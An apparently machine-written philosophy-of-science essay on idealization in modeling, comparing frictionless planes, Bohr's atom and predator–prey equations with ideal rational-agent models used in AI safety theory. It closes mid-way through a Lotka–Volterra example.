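# Idealization in scientific modeling and when simplified agent models inform or mislead

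## Idealizations and the ideal agent

An idealization is an assumption that a modeler knows is false of the system under study but adopts to make the model solvable or easier to understand. Physicists work with frictionless planes, ecologists with infinite populations, and economists with people who never choose badly. *Models in Science*, Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists frictionless planes and fully rational agents together as standard examples. Researchers in economics, decision theory and much of AI safety reason about decision-makers who compute without limit and never err. This sometimes gives nearly the right answer about real decision-makers and sometimes the opposite. Mechanics is the easiest place to learn the difference, because one can put the friction back and recalculate.

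### Leaving out, rounding off, and assuming what is false

Philosophers of science usually separate idealization from abstraction. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) describes the standard view that abstraction omits features the modeler considers irrelevant, while idealization deliberately introduces a falsehood. Most models do both. For example, a model of the solar system that tracks only the planets' positions omits their chemistry without making a false claim about it. If the model also treats every planet as a perfect sphere, it misrepresents their shape.

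The line between abstraction, which omits, and idealization, which distorts, blurs in practice. Sánchez-Dorado's example is Marie Tharp, the oceanographer who mapped the Atlantic floor in the 1950s. Tharp omitted the water from her diagrams, but to draw the exposed mountains she had to invent shadows, as if the sun were shining on the seabed, and she exaggerated the vertical scale fortyfold to make the central ridge visible. Similarly, a calculation that never mentions friction gives the same numbers as one that sets friction to zero, so leaving out something that affects the answer amounts to making a false assumption about it. One proposal that Sánchez-Dorado discusses is to call an omission an abstraction when it does no harm to the model's purpose, and an idealization when it distorts. The classification then depends on what the modeler wants to find out.

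Approximation is different again. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, takes a body falling from rest through a thin medium that resists it slightly. With gravitational acceleration $g$ and a small friction coefficient $k$, its speed after time $t$ is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \dots$$

Someone who keeps the first term and writes $v = gt$ has made an approximation: a slightly inexact statement about the real body. Someone who imagines another body, falling in a vacuum, for which $v = gt$ is exactly true, has introduced an idealization. (Norton gives the name to the imagined system. More often it goes to the false assumption, in this case "no resistance", that produces the system.)

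A good approximation does not guarantee that a well-behaved ideal system matches it exactly. Biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria with an exponential curve, which is never quite right because bacteria come in whole numbers, but which gets better as the colony grows. Even so, no colony of infinitely many bacteria fits the curve perfectly. Norton points out that putting infinity into the growth law yields only the result that infinity equals infinity.

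### The inclined plane

A block on a frictionless slope tilted at an angle $\theta$ accelerates at $g \sin\theta$. With $g$ at 9.8 m/s² and a tilt of 30 degrees, that is 4.9 m/s².

Now add friction. By the simple law in the University of Central Florida's *Applications of Newton’s Laws*, sliding friction equals a coefficient $\mu$, which depends on the two materials, times the force that presses the block against the surface. On a slope the pressing force is the block's weight times $\cos\theta$, so the acceleration becomes

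$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta).$$

The textbook gives a coefficient of 0.05 for shoes sliding on ice. The acceleration is then 9.8 × (0.5 − 0.043), or about 4.5 m/s², so the frictionless figure is too high by a little under a tenth. After ten meters the block is moving at 9.5 m/s, compared with 9.9 m/s in the ideal calculation. As a share of the ideal answer, the error in acceleration is $\mu/\tan\theta$, so halving the friction halves the error.

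The frictionless model can be wrong about whether a block at rest will start to move. Static friction, which holds a resting block in place, is usually stronger than sliding friction. In an exercise from a University of Rhode Island laboratory manual, students measure the static coefficient by slowly tilting a board until a wooden block begins to slide. The coefficient is the tangent of the angle at that moment. At 30 degrees, where the tangent is 0.58, a resting wooden block on wood (coefficient about 0.5) will slide, but a dry steel block on steel (0.6) will not. The frictionless model gives both blocks an acceleration of 4.9 m/s², but the steel block's actual acceleration is zero.

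The frictionless model does worse on a level plane, where gravity has no pull along the surface and friction is the only force left in that direction. Galileo wrote in *Two New Sciences* (1638) that a particle sent along an endless, frictionless horizontal plane keeps moving with a motion "uniform and perpetual". With a friction coefficient of 0.001, a block that starts at 1 m/s loses about 0.01 m/s every second and stops after about 100 seconds, 51 meters on. That coefficient is a fifteenth of the lowest sliding coefficient in the textbook's table, which is for a lubricated joint in the body. With a tenth of that friction, the block takes 17 minutes to stop. Any friction above zero, however small, eventually stops it. Mathematicians call a limit of this kind singular because the answer at zero differs from the answer at every value close to zero.

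The frictionless model of the same level plane is still accurate for the first second. It puts the block 1 meter along, and the block is really at 99.5 centimeters. The model fails only when the question is whether the block ever stops, though the plane, the block and the friction are the same. Whether the idealization is safe therefore depends on the question being asked. Norton gives a more everyday example, in which a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if one wants to know how the block stacks, but not if one wants to know how it floats.

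Closeness to the ideal can also be misleading. According to the Central Florida textbook, perfectly smooth, clean surfaces of similar material would stick together in a cold weld, so polishing two surfaces does not bring them steadily nearer to zero friction. The friction law is also an idealization, and a poor one for lubricated surfaces or high speeds.

In the passage from the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles*, Simplicio objects that a truly flat plane leads away from the center of the Earth in both directions, so anything rolling along it is going uphill, and that air slows everything down. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, grants both points but replies that the resulting errors are small. Cannon shots never exceed four miles, and the center of the Earth is about four thousand miles away, so a cannonball's path stays very close to a parabola, though the difference would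 be great for a path that ran all the way to the center. The effect of air is also small for balls of lead and oak that fall 200 cubits, which finish less than a hundredth of that distance apart. Salviati concludes that one should use the theorems "with such limitations as experience will teach".

Philosophers still disagree about how much checking an idealized model needs. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that scientists can justify such a model only within some range of conditions, and that part of justifying it is finding the limits of that range. They point out that some famous idealizations failed, including Einstein's static universe.

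### Beliefs, utilities and policies

The ideal agent is a modeled decision-maker with consistent beliefs and preferences that always picks the best available option by its own lights. Its beliefs take the form of probabilities: a number between 0 and 1 for each way the world might be, adding up to 1. Its preferences take the form of utilities, numbers that measure how much it wants each outcome. To evaluate an act $A$, the agent multiplies the utility $U(o)$ of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability $P_A(o)$ of that outcome if it does $A$, and adds the products up:

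$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o).$$

This is the expected utility of the act, and the agent chooses the act for which it is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone about to take a long walk who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home means getting wet (0) if it rains and walking dry and free (10) if it does not. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it. If the utilities are instead 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Utilities therefore have to record how strongly the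 agent prefers one outcome to another, not just how the agent ranks them.

With the original numbers, the walker should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 0.5. Suppose the right probability is 0.51 but the walker believes it is 0.49. This small error makes the walker leave the umbrella at home, but it lowers the expected value only slightly, since at 0.51 taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4.9. A model that is slightly wrong about an agent's beliefs can therefore give the wrong act even when its estimate of how well the agent does is nearly right.

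One reason to model agents as expected utility maximizers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out. It applies to an agent that can rank all its prospects without going in circles, treats no prospect as infinitely better than another, and never changes its preference between two prospects when both are mixed with the same third one. For any such agent, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not show that real agents meet these conditions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents such results as one answer to why agents should fit the model at all. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes expected utility maximization as the standard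 assumption about rationality in machine learning and AI safety.

Most interesting decisions come in sequences, where each act changes what the agent can do next. The usual model for these is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states that the world can be in,
- a set of actions,
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and
- a reward, which is a number attached to what happens at each step.

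"Markov" means that the present state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect to collect by following it. An optimal policy has the highest value. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that picking such a policy is again expected utility maximization, with summed rewards as the utility. Modelers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. At 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 fifteen steps away counts for 0.86.

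Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy on the same task. Suppose one slot machine pays a coin six times in ten and another pays five times in ten. Over 100 pulls, the best policy earns 60 coins on average. An agent that alternates between the machines earns 55, so its regret is 5. An agent that keeps using the worse machine on one pull in ten adds an average of 0.01 to its regret per pull for as long as it does so. If its mistakes become rarer and rarer, total regret may still grow, but regret per pull falls toward zero. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this as convergence to optimal play, measured against an agent that knows everything in advance.

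### What the ideal agent assumes

Models of this family differ in detail, but they tend to share five assumptions that are false of any real decision-maker.

- The agent has unlimited computation. Anyone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must already know every logical consequence of those beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage saw where this leads: a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. When the agent sees only part of the state of the world, Murphy calls finding the optimal policy "wildly intractable". AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs all computable environments by simplicity and plans perfectly, is not computable at all, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges.
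- The truth is among the hypotheses that the agent considers. Evidence moves probability around between hypotheses that already have some. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the agent sees. Something similar holds for learning algorithms: their designers tune them to a class of decision processes, and a guarantee of low regret over that class is no guarantee outside it.
- A clean boundary separates the agent from its world. Actions go out, observations and rewards come in, and nothing else crosses. A real decision-maker is an embedded agent, part of the world it reasons about and made of the same stuff. Alcohol changes a person's judgment, and a power cut stops a program halfway through its plan.
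- The agent's goals stay fixed. The theory allows any goals whatever, but one utility or reward function has to cover the whole period. People change their minds. That need not make them irrational, because the conditions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concern preferences at a single moment and do not forbid wanting something else next year.
- The agent optimizes perfectly. This goes beyond having enough computation, since a person can know exactly which act is best and still slip. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) loosens the assumption by adding a margin: the agent reliably rejects an option only if some alternative beats it by more than that margin. In the first umbrella case, taking the umbrella wins by 1. If the margin is 0.5, an observer can still predict the choice. If it is 2, the observer cannot.

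These assumptions are false, as "no friction" is false of every slope on Earth, but it matters more which of a model's conclusions shift only a little when an assumption is relaxed and which reverse. An agent that optimizes slightly less than perfectly might behave almost as the theory predicts, just as a block on an icy 30-degree slope slides almost as it would without friction. Other conclusions might hold only for a perfect optimizer, just as a sliding object keeps moving forever only if there is no friction at all.

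## Three reasons to idealize and what each would justify in a model of AI

Whether a false assumption is acceptable depends partly on why the modeler made it. A physicist who ignores air resistance because the equations are too hard is expected to restore it once someone can solve them. A physicist who ignores it because it makes no difference to a falling lead ball has no need to restore it, but could be wrong that it makes no difference. Philosophers had defended idealization on many such grounds, with little sign of agreement, when Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, sorted the practice into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization. Each kind has a different justification and so has to be tested differently. Anyone who offers the ideal agent as a model of AI therefore has to say which justification applies.

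### Simplifying now and correcting later

A Galilean idealization is a distortion that makes a problem solvable. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them, but he had no vacuum, so he studied the least resistant medium available and assumed that a vacuum would be much the same. The excuse is temporary. As Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, summarize the idea, it lapses once mathematics or computing power catches up with the detail. Ernan McMullin, whose 1985 account Weisberg draws on, did not seem to require that anyone actually carry out the correction, only that the theory show a principled way to do it. A pendulum model without air resistance passes easily, because the air is one more term in the force. (Philosophers disagree about how literal the correction must be. Luo and Chua also accept comparisons between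 models and checks by measurement, while Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, doubt that idealizing is a step one can simply reverse.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Ronald Laymon's 1991 condition that a system's behavior must get closer to the ideal as its properties do. Acceleration on an icy slope meets this condition, but whether a block sliding on a level plane ever stops does not, because even slight friction eventually stops it.

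The ideal agent would qualify only if a series of corrections led from unlimited computation and perfect optimization to something like the systems people build. The most explicit attempt at such a series is probably the learning-theoretic agenda of the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who first described it in 2018 and later updated it. Kosoy aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She starts from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable agent, and works through a list of its problems.

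One item on the list is computation. For Markov decision processes with few states, algorithms can learn to act almost optimally in a reasonable time. But the work grows with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of objects in the world. A world of $n$ objects, each of which can be in $m$ conditions, has $m^n$ states, so ten objects with ten conditions each give ten billion states. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" language for describing environments, one that exploits their structure (parts that do not interact, processes on different time scales) so that finding a good policy stays feasible. She has several candidates, but none is complete.

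Mistakes that an agent cannot undo are harder to accommodate. Suppose that in one possible world action A leads to a reward of −1 at every step forever and action B to +1, and that in another world the rewards are swapped. The agent must choose before it knows which world it is in. Whichever action it takes, in one of the two worlds it will earn two points less than the best policy at every later step. No learning algorithm can therefore guarantee that regret per step will shrink to zero in both worlds. Theorists usually get their guarantees by assuming that there are no such traps, but real environments contain many. Putting the traps back removes the standard by which the theory judges a learner, so a new one is needed, whereas adding friction to the icy slope only changes a number slightly.

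In her updated account, Kosoy writes that progress has been good for the hours spent and that no obstacle has cast doubt on the whole project, but that most of the work remains. This makes the ideal agent what Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, calls an "early-step" assumption, which later versions of the model will relax. That is a respectable reason to study the ideal agent but a weak one for drawing conclusions about existing systems, especially as Kosoy's corrections are meant to lead to a different kind of system, an AI that someone could prove to be aligned under reasonable assumptions. She thinks it plausible that deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, already learns in roughly the frugal way she wants to describe. If so, the corrected model would also describe existing systems, but she gives the theory of deep learning a lower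 priority.

Kosoy argues for doing the mathematics anyway by posing a dilemma about any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands. If an AI lacks it, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, misaligned AIs. If an AI has it and nobody knows why or how, the AI is probably misaligned itself, since few designs turn out well. She treats theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as evidence for expected utility, not proof, and gives more weight to how much working theory rests on it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. The dilemma is a fair argument for having some theory of agency, at least if one accepts that good designs are rare, but it does not show that an ideal agent is the right place to start.

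### Whether there is a limit to start from

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised that doubt in 2018 under the name "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which has a precise equation, with fitness, which is indispensable to biology but has no simple formula because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to be more like momentum, and finds it natural that there should be one ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm. Ngo was skeptical. When a friend told him that a vastly more intelligent version of himself could not function with contradictory moral preferences, he replied that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork, as people are.

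Ngo granted that treating people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals predicts everyday behavior quite well. He asked what happens when theorists extend that model to much smarter agents. Doing so might be like using Newton's physics in place of Einstein's, which works except in unusual cases, or like cavemen reasoning about outer space from their experience of throwing rocks.

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Ngo had misplaced the disagreement. Demski saw rationality as closer to fitness than to momentum. Fitness is messy, but biologists have built good theory on it, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. On this view, a researcher who wants a theory of rationality is like a biologist who, before evolution was discovered,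 noticed the similarities between animals and wanted a theory to explain them.

By 2020 Ngo had restated the point, and now thought the core disagreement was how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence reveals about the AI systems that people worry about. One mind can be more intelligent than another without there being a perfectly rational mind, just as one organism can be fitter than another without there being any such thing as perfect fitness. Einstein made progress by imagining ever higher speeds, but Ngo was unsure whether anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived arbitrarily long or had arbitrarily many children, though Malthus perhaps did something similar with populations.

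This is a stronger objection than the momentum comparison, because Laymon's condition requires a system at the limit for real ones to approach. Even so, Norton's exponential curve fits a bacterial colony more closely as the colony grows, although no infinite colony exists for it to fit exactly. Similarly, some regularities could hold more closely as AI systems become more capable, even if "perfectly rational agent" turns out to describe nothing.

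Demski answered that agent foundations inherited its ideal of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory rather than choosing it, and that the field tries to break this ideal down and fit it into the physical world. One example is logical induction, which concerns reasoners with limited computing resources. He conceded that some of the results still require infinite or enormous computing power, and that his account of the field "feels a bit fake but somewhat useful". Ngo replied that if the starting point is incoherent, trying to fit it into the physical world will not get far. Demski pointed to gamblers and statisticians, who get plenty of use out of probabilities and expected values.

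A third researcher in the exchange proposed a more practical criterion, which was whether a theory is precise enough to build on. A programmer who adds two numbers need not think about circuits, because the addition is right essentially every time, and so engineers can stack many layers of such components. A theory that makes only rough predictions supports conclusions one step away from it, but not further conclusions built on those. This researcher guessed that no theory of rationality would be precise enough. Demski agreed that this was the crux. He had also argued that a case for safety, like a case for computer security, can do without exact predictions if it rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely. The reply was that the assumptions must then be about the system someone actually builds, and this seems right. Demski's defense is Galilean, because it justifies the ideal by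 the corrected theories that come out of it, so it does not cover conclusions drawn directly from the uncorrected ideal.

### Keeping only what makes the difference

In minimalist idealization, the modeler keeps the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and deliberately falsifies the rest, with no need to correct them later. The usual example is Boyle's law, by which halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. The explanation assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. They do, but at low pressure including collisions would not change the prediction. The philosopher Michael Strevens considers the false assumption informative because it marks collisions as irrelevant. Robert Batterman, another philosopher whom Weisberg places in this category, starts from cases in which materials with very different microscopic makeup behave alike on a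 large scale. He argues that a drastically simple model can explain them all if it shares their large-scale behavior, though critics doubt that this works unless the model and the materials also have some other feature in common.

A minimalist would defend the ideal agent by claiming that beliefs, goals and the choice of the best act explain what a trained network does, and that its architecture, training data and random errors matter as little as the collisions. Economists have long made this kind of claim about people. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that political economy considers people only as seekers of wealth, held back by a dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries. Mäki reads this as a claim that other motives have a negligible effect in economic life, which may be true even if people do not quite maximize anything. Mill limited the claim to conduct whose main object is wealth.

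Having good reason to ignore interfering influences does not show that the main influence exists. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that if physicists may assume a vacuum, economists may assume that firms maximize profit. Mäki objects that the two assumptions do different jobs. Assuming a vacuum sets every influence other than gravity to zero, and the equivalent in economics is assuming that motives other than profit have no strength. Profit maximization corresponds to gravity, the influence whose effects the model isolates, so being allowed to ignore the air does not justify assuming that firms maximize profit. In a model of AI, unlimited computation and freedom from error correspond to the vacuum. They remove whatever would hinder a push toward the best outcome, but the network must already have that push.

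Training certainly involves optimization, because it adjusts a network's parameters to improve a score. But optimization can explain a system's behavior even if the system itself optimizes nothing. Biologists often predict an animal's traits by working out which ones would be best for it, without assuming that the animal calculates anything. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a view on which such a model explains a trait if it represents the role of natural selection correctly and distorts only influences that were irrelevant, such as migration or random drift. An optimality model could likewise explain why a network does well on the tasks it was trained for, without showing whether the network pursues a goal of its own in new situations. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm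 strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. He argues that such systems do not themselves seek reward and that the training need not produce an agent.

Coherence is also a doubtful difference-maker because, as Drexler notes, trivial agents can readily satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A program that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies every condition, with a utility function that assigns the same number to everything. So does a program whose only goal is a correct translation of the sentence it has been given. These programs differ from the agents in worrying scenarios in the scope of their goals, and Drexler denies that high intelligence brings broad goals with it.

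Claims about which factors make the difference can also fail when tested. Strevens and Philip Kitcher had each used idealized scientists to model how scientists divide themselves among research projects. In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) used computer simulations to weaken those idealizations and found that under some conditions the outcome was qualitatively the opposite of the original. A comparable test for a trained network would vary how coherent it is, or how well it optimizes, and see which of its behaviors change. Without such a test, the minimalist defense is a hypothesis about networks that theorems about ideal agents cannot confirm.

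The model's falsity does not refute it either. Kirchhoff (2025) criticizes philosophers who see idealizations in theories of the brain and conclude that the theories are mere instruments, an inference he and his coauthors call the "literalist fallacy". In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) raises a more radical objection, doubting that one can generally divide a model into accurate parts and harmlessly false ones.

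### Keeping several models

In multiple-models idealization, the modeler keeps several incompatible models and does not expect one to replace the others. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument in 1966 that desirable qualities in a model trade off, so making it more precise makes it less general. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which forecasts with three incompatible models.

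Drexler's proposal could be used alongside the ideal-agent model in this way. He observes that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, starts from how developers produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform, and regards agents as one class of product among many. It also covers collections of systems, which the single-agent model describes poorly because a group of rational agents need not behave like one. Suppose three agents rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function can represent these group preferences, even though each agent's ranking is consistent.

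The two models draw attention to different dangers. In the agent model, the danger comes from the goals of a single powerful system. Drexler writes that AI services carry "ample risks" of their own, including that bad actors will use them and that they will make dangerous agents easier to build. He also presents the services model partly as a recommendation, so how well it describes AI depends on whether developers follow it. Every company that builds a broad, self-directed agent makes the model less accurate.

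*Idealization in epistemology*, by Thorstad, reviews a book by the philosopher Daniel Greco, who holds that modelers must use good judgment to decide which model to use when, with no master framework to supply the rules. Greco's example is David Lewis, who used to believe that Nassau Street ran east-west, that the nearby railroad ran north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Greco would attribute one consistent set of beliefs to Lewis to explain what he says about the street, and a different consistent set to explain what he says about the railroad. Thorstad replies that if there is a fact about what Lewis believed, we should hope for better than two contradictory descriptions.

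Thorstad would rather decide by evidence, one domain at a time. Models of people as Bayesian reasoners are popular in research on perception and memory, but they have done much worse on how people perceive risk and monitor their own thinking. Thorstad's approach seems better for AI, where judgment alone would let each side of a dispute keep the model it already liked. Under this approach, an ideal-agent model that predicts a system's moves in a board game would need separate evidence before we trusted it to predict how the system will respond to an order to shut down.

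In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley argues that Weisberg's third category misdescribes how climate scientists use groups of models and is not a kind of idealization. (He also finds Weisberg's minimalist category too minimal.) According to Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, climate scientists run many complex models together to make projections more robust and to measure their uncertainty. Levins had a different aim. He wanted simple models alongside realistic ones because they serve different purposes. Walmsley takes up Levins's case in *The strategy of model building in climate science*. He argues that the most realistic climate models need data that nobody can get, strain the available computers and are too complicated for a person to understand, so researchers should also compare them with much simpler models.

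If Walmsley is right, having a rival model available does not justify any of the idealizations in the ideal agent model. Unlimited computation would still need a Galilean, minimalist or other defense. The climate case also gives a reason for caution when models agree. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, report the common criticism that multi-model climate ensembles are "ensembles of opportunity", assembled from the models research centers already had rather than designed to cover the range of uncertainty. AIXI, optimal policies and expected utility maximizers are a similar collection. They were already available to theorists and share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence.

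Rohwer and Rice think the list is too short. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised to explain why animals of the same species so often hold back in fights. Two animals compete for a resource worth $V$. Hawks fight until they win or are injured, at a cost $C$ greater than $V$, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. If a fraction $p$ of the population are hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

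$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V = (1-p)\frac{V}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{V}{C}.$$

In the hawk-dove game, a quarter of the population will be hawks if injury lowers fitness by four times as much as the resource raises it. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and does not accurately represent any real species. It shows that selection acting on individuals could produce restraint, which biologists had thought must have evolved for the good of the species. Rohwer and Rice argue that correcting the assumptions would not help the model show this.

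Some ideal-agent arguments about AI are best read as "how-possibly" reasoning. They can show that a harmful behavior requires only a goal and the competence to pursue it, without malice or malfunction. For that purpose, it hardly matters that no real system has unlimited computation. But these arguments don't show how likely a trained system is to behave that way. Mäki treats how-possibly reasoning as one of several functions of idealizations, another of which is to provide a benchmark. Regret is a benchmark in his sense. It is used to measure learners rather than describe them, so the fact that no real learner has zero regret is not an objection to it. It is also a mistake to treat the benchmark as a forecast of what learners will become.

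## Checking an idealization by adding detail back

The most direct test of an idealization is to replace the false assumption with a more realistic one and see whether the conclusion still holds. Philosophers call this de-idealization. Adding friction to the model of a block on an icy slope takes one extra term in an equation, but most models are harder to de-idealize.

### The hydrogen atom

In 1913 Niels Bohr modeled hydrogen as an electron circling a fixed nucleus, with the odd restriction that the electron can occupy only certain orbits. The orbit numbered $n$ has the energy

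$$E_n = -\frac{13.6\ \text{eV}}{n^2},$$

and the atom gives off light of a definite color when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. Physicists knew from the start that parts of this were false. No nucleus is heavy enough to stay perfectly still, and an electron in the lowest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, fast enough for relativity to matter a little. Even so, as Luo and Chua recount, Bohr's value for the constant that fixes the positions of hydrogen's spectral lines agreed with measurement to three figures.

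Arnold Sommerfeld put relativity back in 1916. To a good approximation, his energies are

$$E_{n,k} = -\frac{13.6\ \text{eV}}{n^2}\left[1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\left(\frac{n}{k} - \frac{3}{4}\right)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is about 1/137 and $k$, a whole number from 1 to $n$, measures how round the orbit is. For the lowest orbit the correction is about one part in 75,000. (Letting the nucleus move makes a bigger difference, about one part in 1,800.) If $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, Sommerfeld's formula turns back into Bohr's, so Bohr's energies did not depend on ignoring relativity. But where Bohr has one energy for $n = 2$, Sommerfeld has two, 0.000045 eV apart, and the real spectrum does contain pairs of lines very close together. Bohr's model is fine for predicting the color of the light and wrong about how many lines a good instrument will show.

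In 2004 the philosopher John Earman made this kind of check a principle, saying that an effect is not genuine "if it disappears when the idealizations are removed". Hydrogen's separate energy levels pass because they remain after Sommerfeld's correction, but the endless sliding of a block on a frictionless level plane fails because the block stops once friction is added back.

Anyone who applies Earman's principle needs a separate reason to think that the new assumption is closer to the truth than the idealization it replaces. Bohr also assumed that an orbiting electron gives off no radiation, although the electrodynamics of his day implied that it must. Adding that radiation back makes the electron spiral into the nucleus in far less than a billionth of a second, so the model no longer allows stable atoms. Real atoms are stable, so the supposed correction was the mistake.

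### Whether anyone can add everything back

Knuuttila and Morgan object that scientists usually begin with something simple and build on it, whereas talk of adding detail back suggests that they begin with the real world, simplify it, and could retrace their steps. Restoring a missing cause can change how the causes already in the model behave, and influences that are each too small to matter alone can matter together. Some assumptions are there only to make the mathematics work. For example, if an economic model has people draw their valuations of a good from a continuous probability distribution, it is hard to say whether a discrete distribution would be more realistic, because people may not form valuations by drawing from a distribution at all.

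The philosopher Angela Potochnik calls idealizations in science rampant and unchecked. She thinks some are permanent because nobody is trying to remove them, and that scientists make little effort even to control their influence.

Luo and Chua reply that these criticisms apply to the demand that a modeler recover a complete description of the system, and that nobody should demand this because no one has such a description of anything. By that standard, physicists in the 1920s had no justification for using Bohr's model, since they did not know that a proton has parts. Luo and Chua ask only that the modeler show that the model is close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. They find that physicists do this in three ways.

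Sometimes the ideal model belongs to a family of models and corresponds to setting certain numbers to zero. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, ignores both the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation restores them with two constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation differ by less than half a percent. At a density where the ideal law gives 100 times atmospheric pressure, the van der Waals equation gives only about 60. The comparison justifies using the ideal law at low pressure and shows where to stop using it.

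When no such family exists, physicists can look for the same feature in a model built differently. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and for a long time many suspected that this assumption produced the singularity at the center, where gravity becomes infinite. Physicists could not test this by gradually relaxing the symmetry, because the equations were too hard to solve without it. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, with no symmetry required. Their theorems assumed a kind of surface from which light cannot escape outward, and later mathematicians showed that such surfaces form from fairly ordinary starting conditions. The meaning of "singularity" also shifted slightly, from infinite curvature to a path through spacetime that comes to an end, so Luo and Chua have to argue that the two notions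 are close enough. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons across fields, such as using radio waves to support the claim that gravitational waves carry energy.

Finally, physicists refine a model over many years and track how far its predictions differ from measurements. To a first approximation, Isaac Newton's theory of gravity gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit rotates. Some astronomers began to doubt the theory, but the discrepancy disappeared when Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further. Bohr's model passed the relativity check, but it kept disagreeing with other experiments however much physicists refined it, and they were giving it up even before Erwin Schrödinger supplied a replacement. A model can therefore hold up when one false assumption is corrected and still be wrong about something more basic.

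This seems a good answer to Knuuttila and Morgan, at least for physics. It is less clear how well it applies in other fields, because physicists can usually use a well-tested theory to judge which of two models is more realistic. Ecologists often lack such a theory, and so does anyone who models intelligent agents.

### Predators, prey and poison

Levins also proposed a method for such fields in his 1966 paper. A scientist who cannot tell how much error each simplification introduces can study several models that share a core but simplify in different ways, and look for results they have in common. Levins wrote, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to agreement between different senses and different instruments. When applied to models, the practice is called robustness analysis. It overlaps with de-idealization but does not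 require making the models more realistic.

The standard example comes from fishing. Statistics from the Adriatic seemed to show that predatory fish became relatively more common during the First World War, when there was less fishing, and less common again afterwards. (Critics have disputed the figures since the 1920s.) Vito Volterra explained the shift with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had arrived at independently. With $V$ for the number of prey and $P$ for the number of predators, both in thousands,

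$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP.$$

Left alone, prey multiply at the rate $r$ and predators die at the rate $m$. $a$ measures how efficiently predators catch prey, and $b$ is how many new predators each catch supports. If $r = 1$, $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$ and $m = 0.5$, the prey population holds steady when there are $P = r/a = 10$ predators, and the predator population holds steady when there are $V = m/(ab) = 10$ prey, so 10 of each is an equilibrium.

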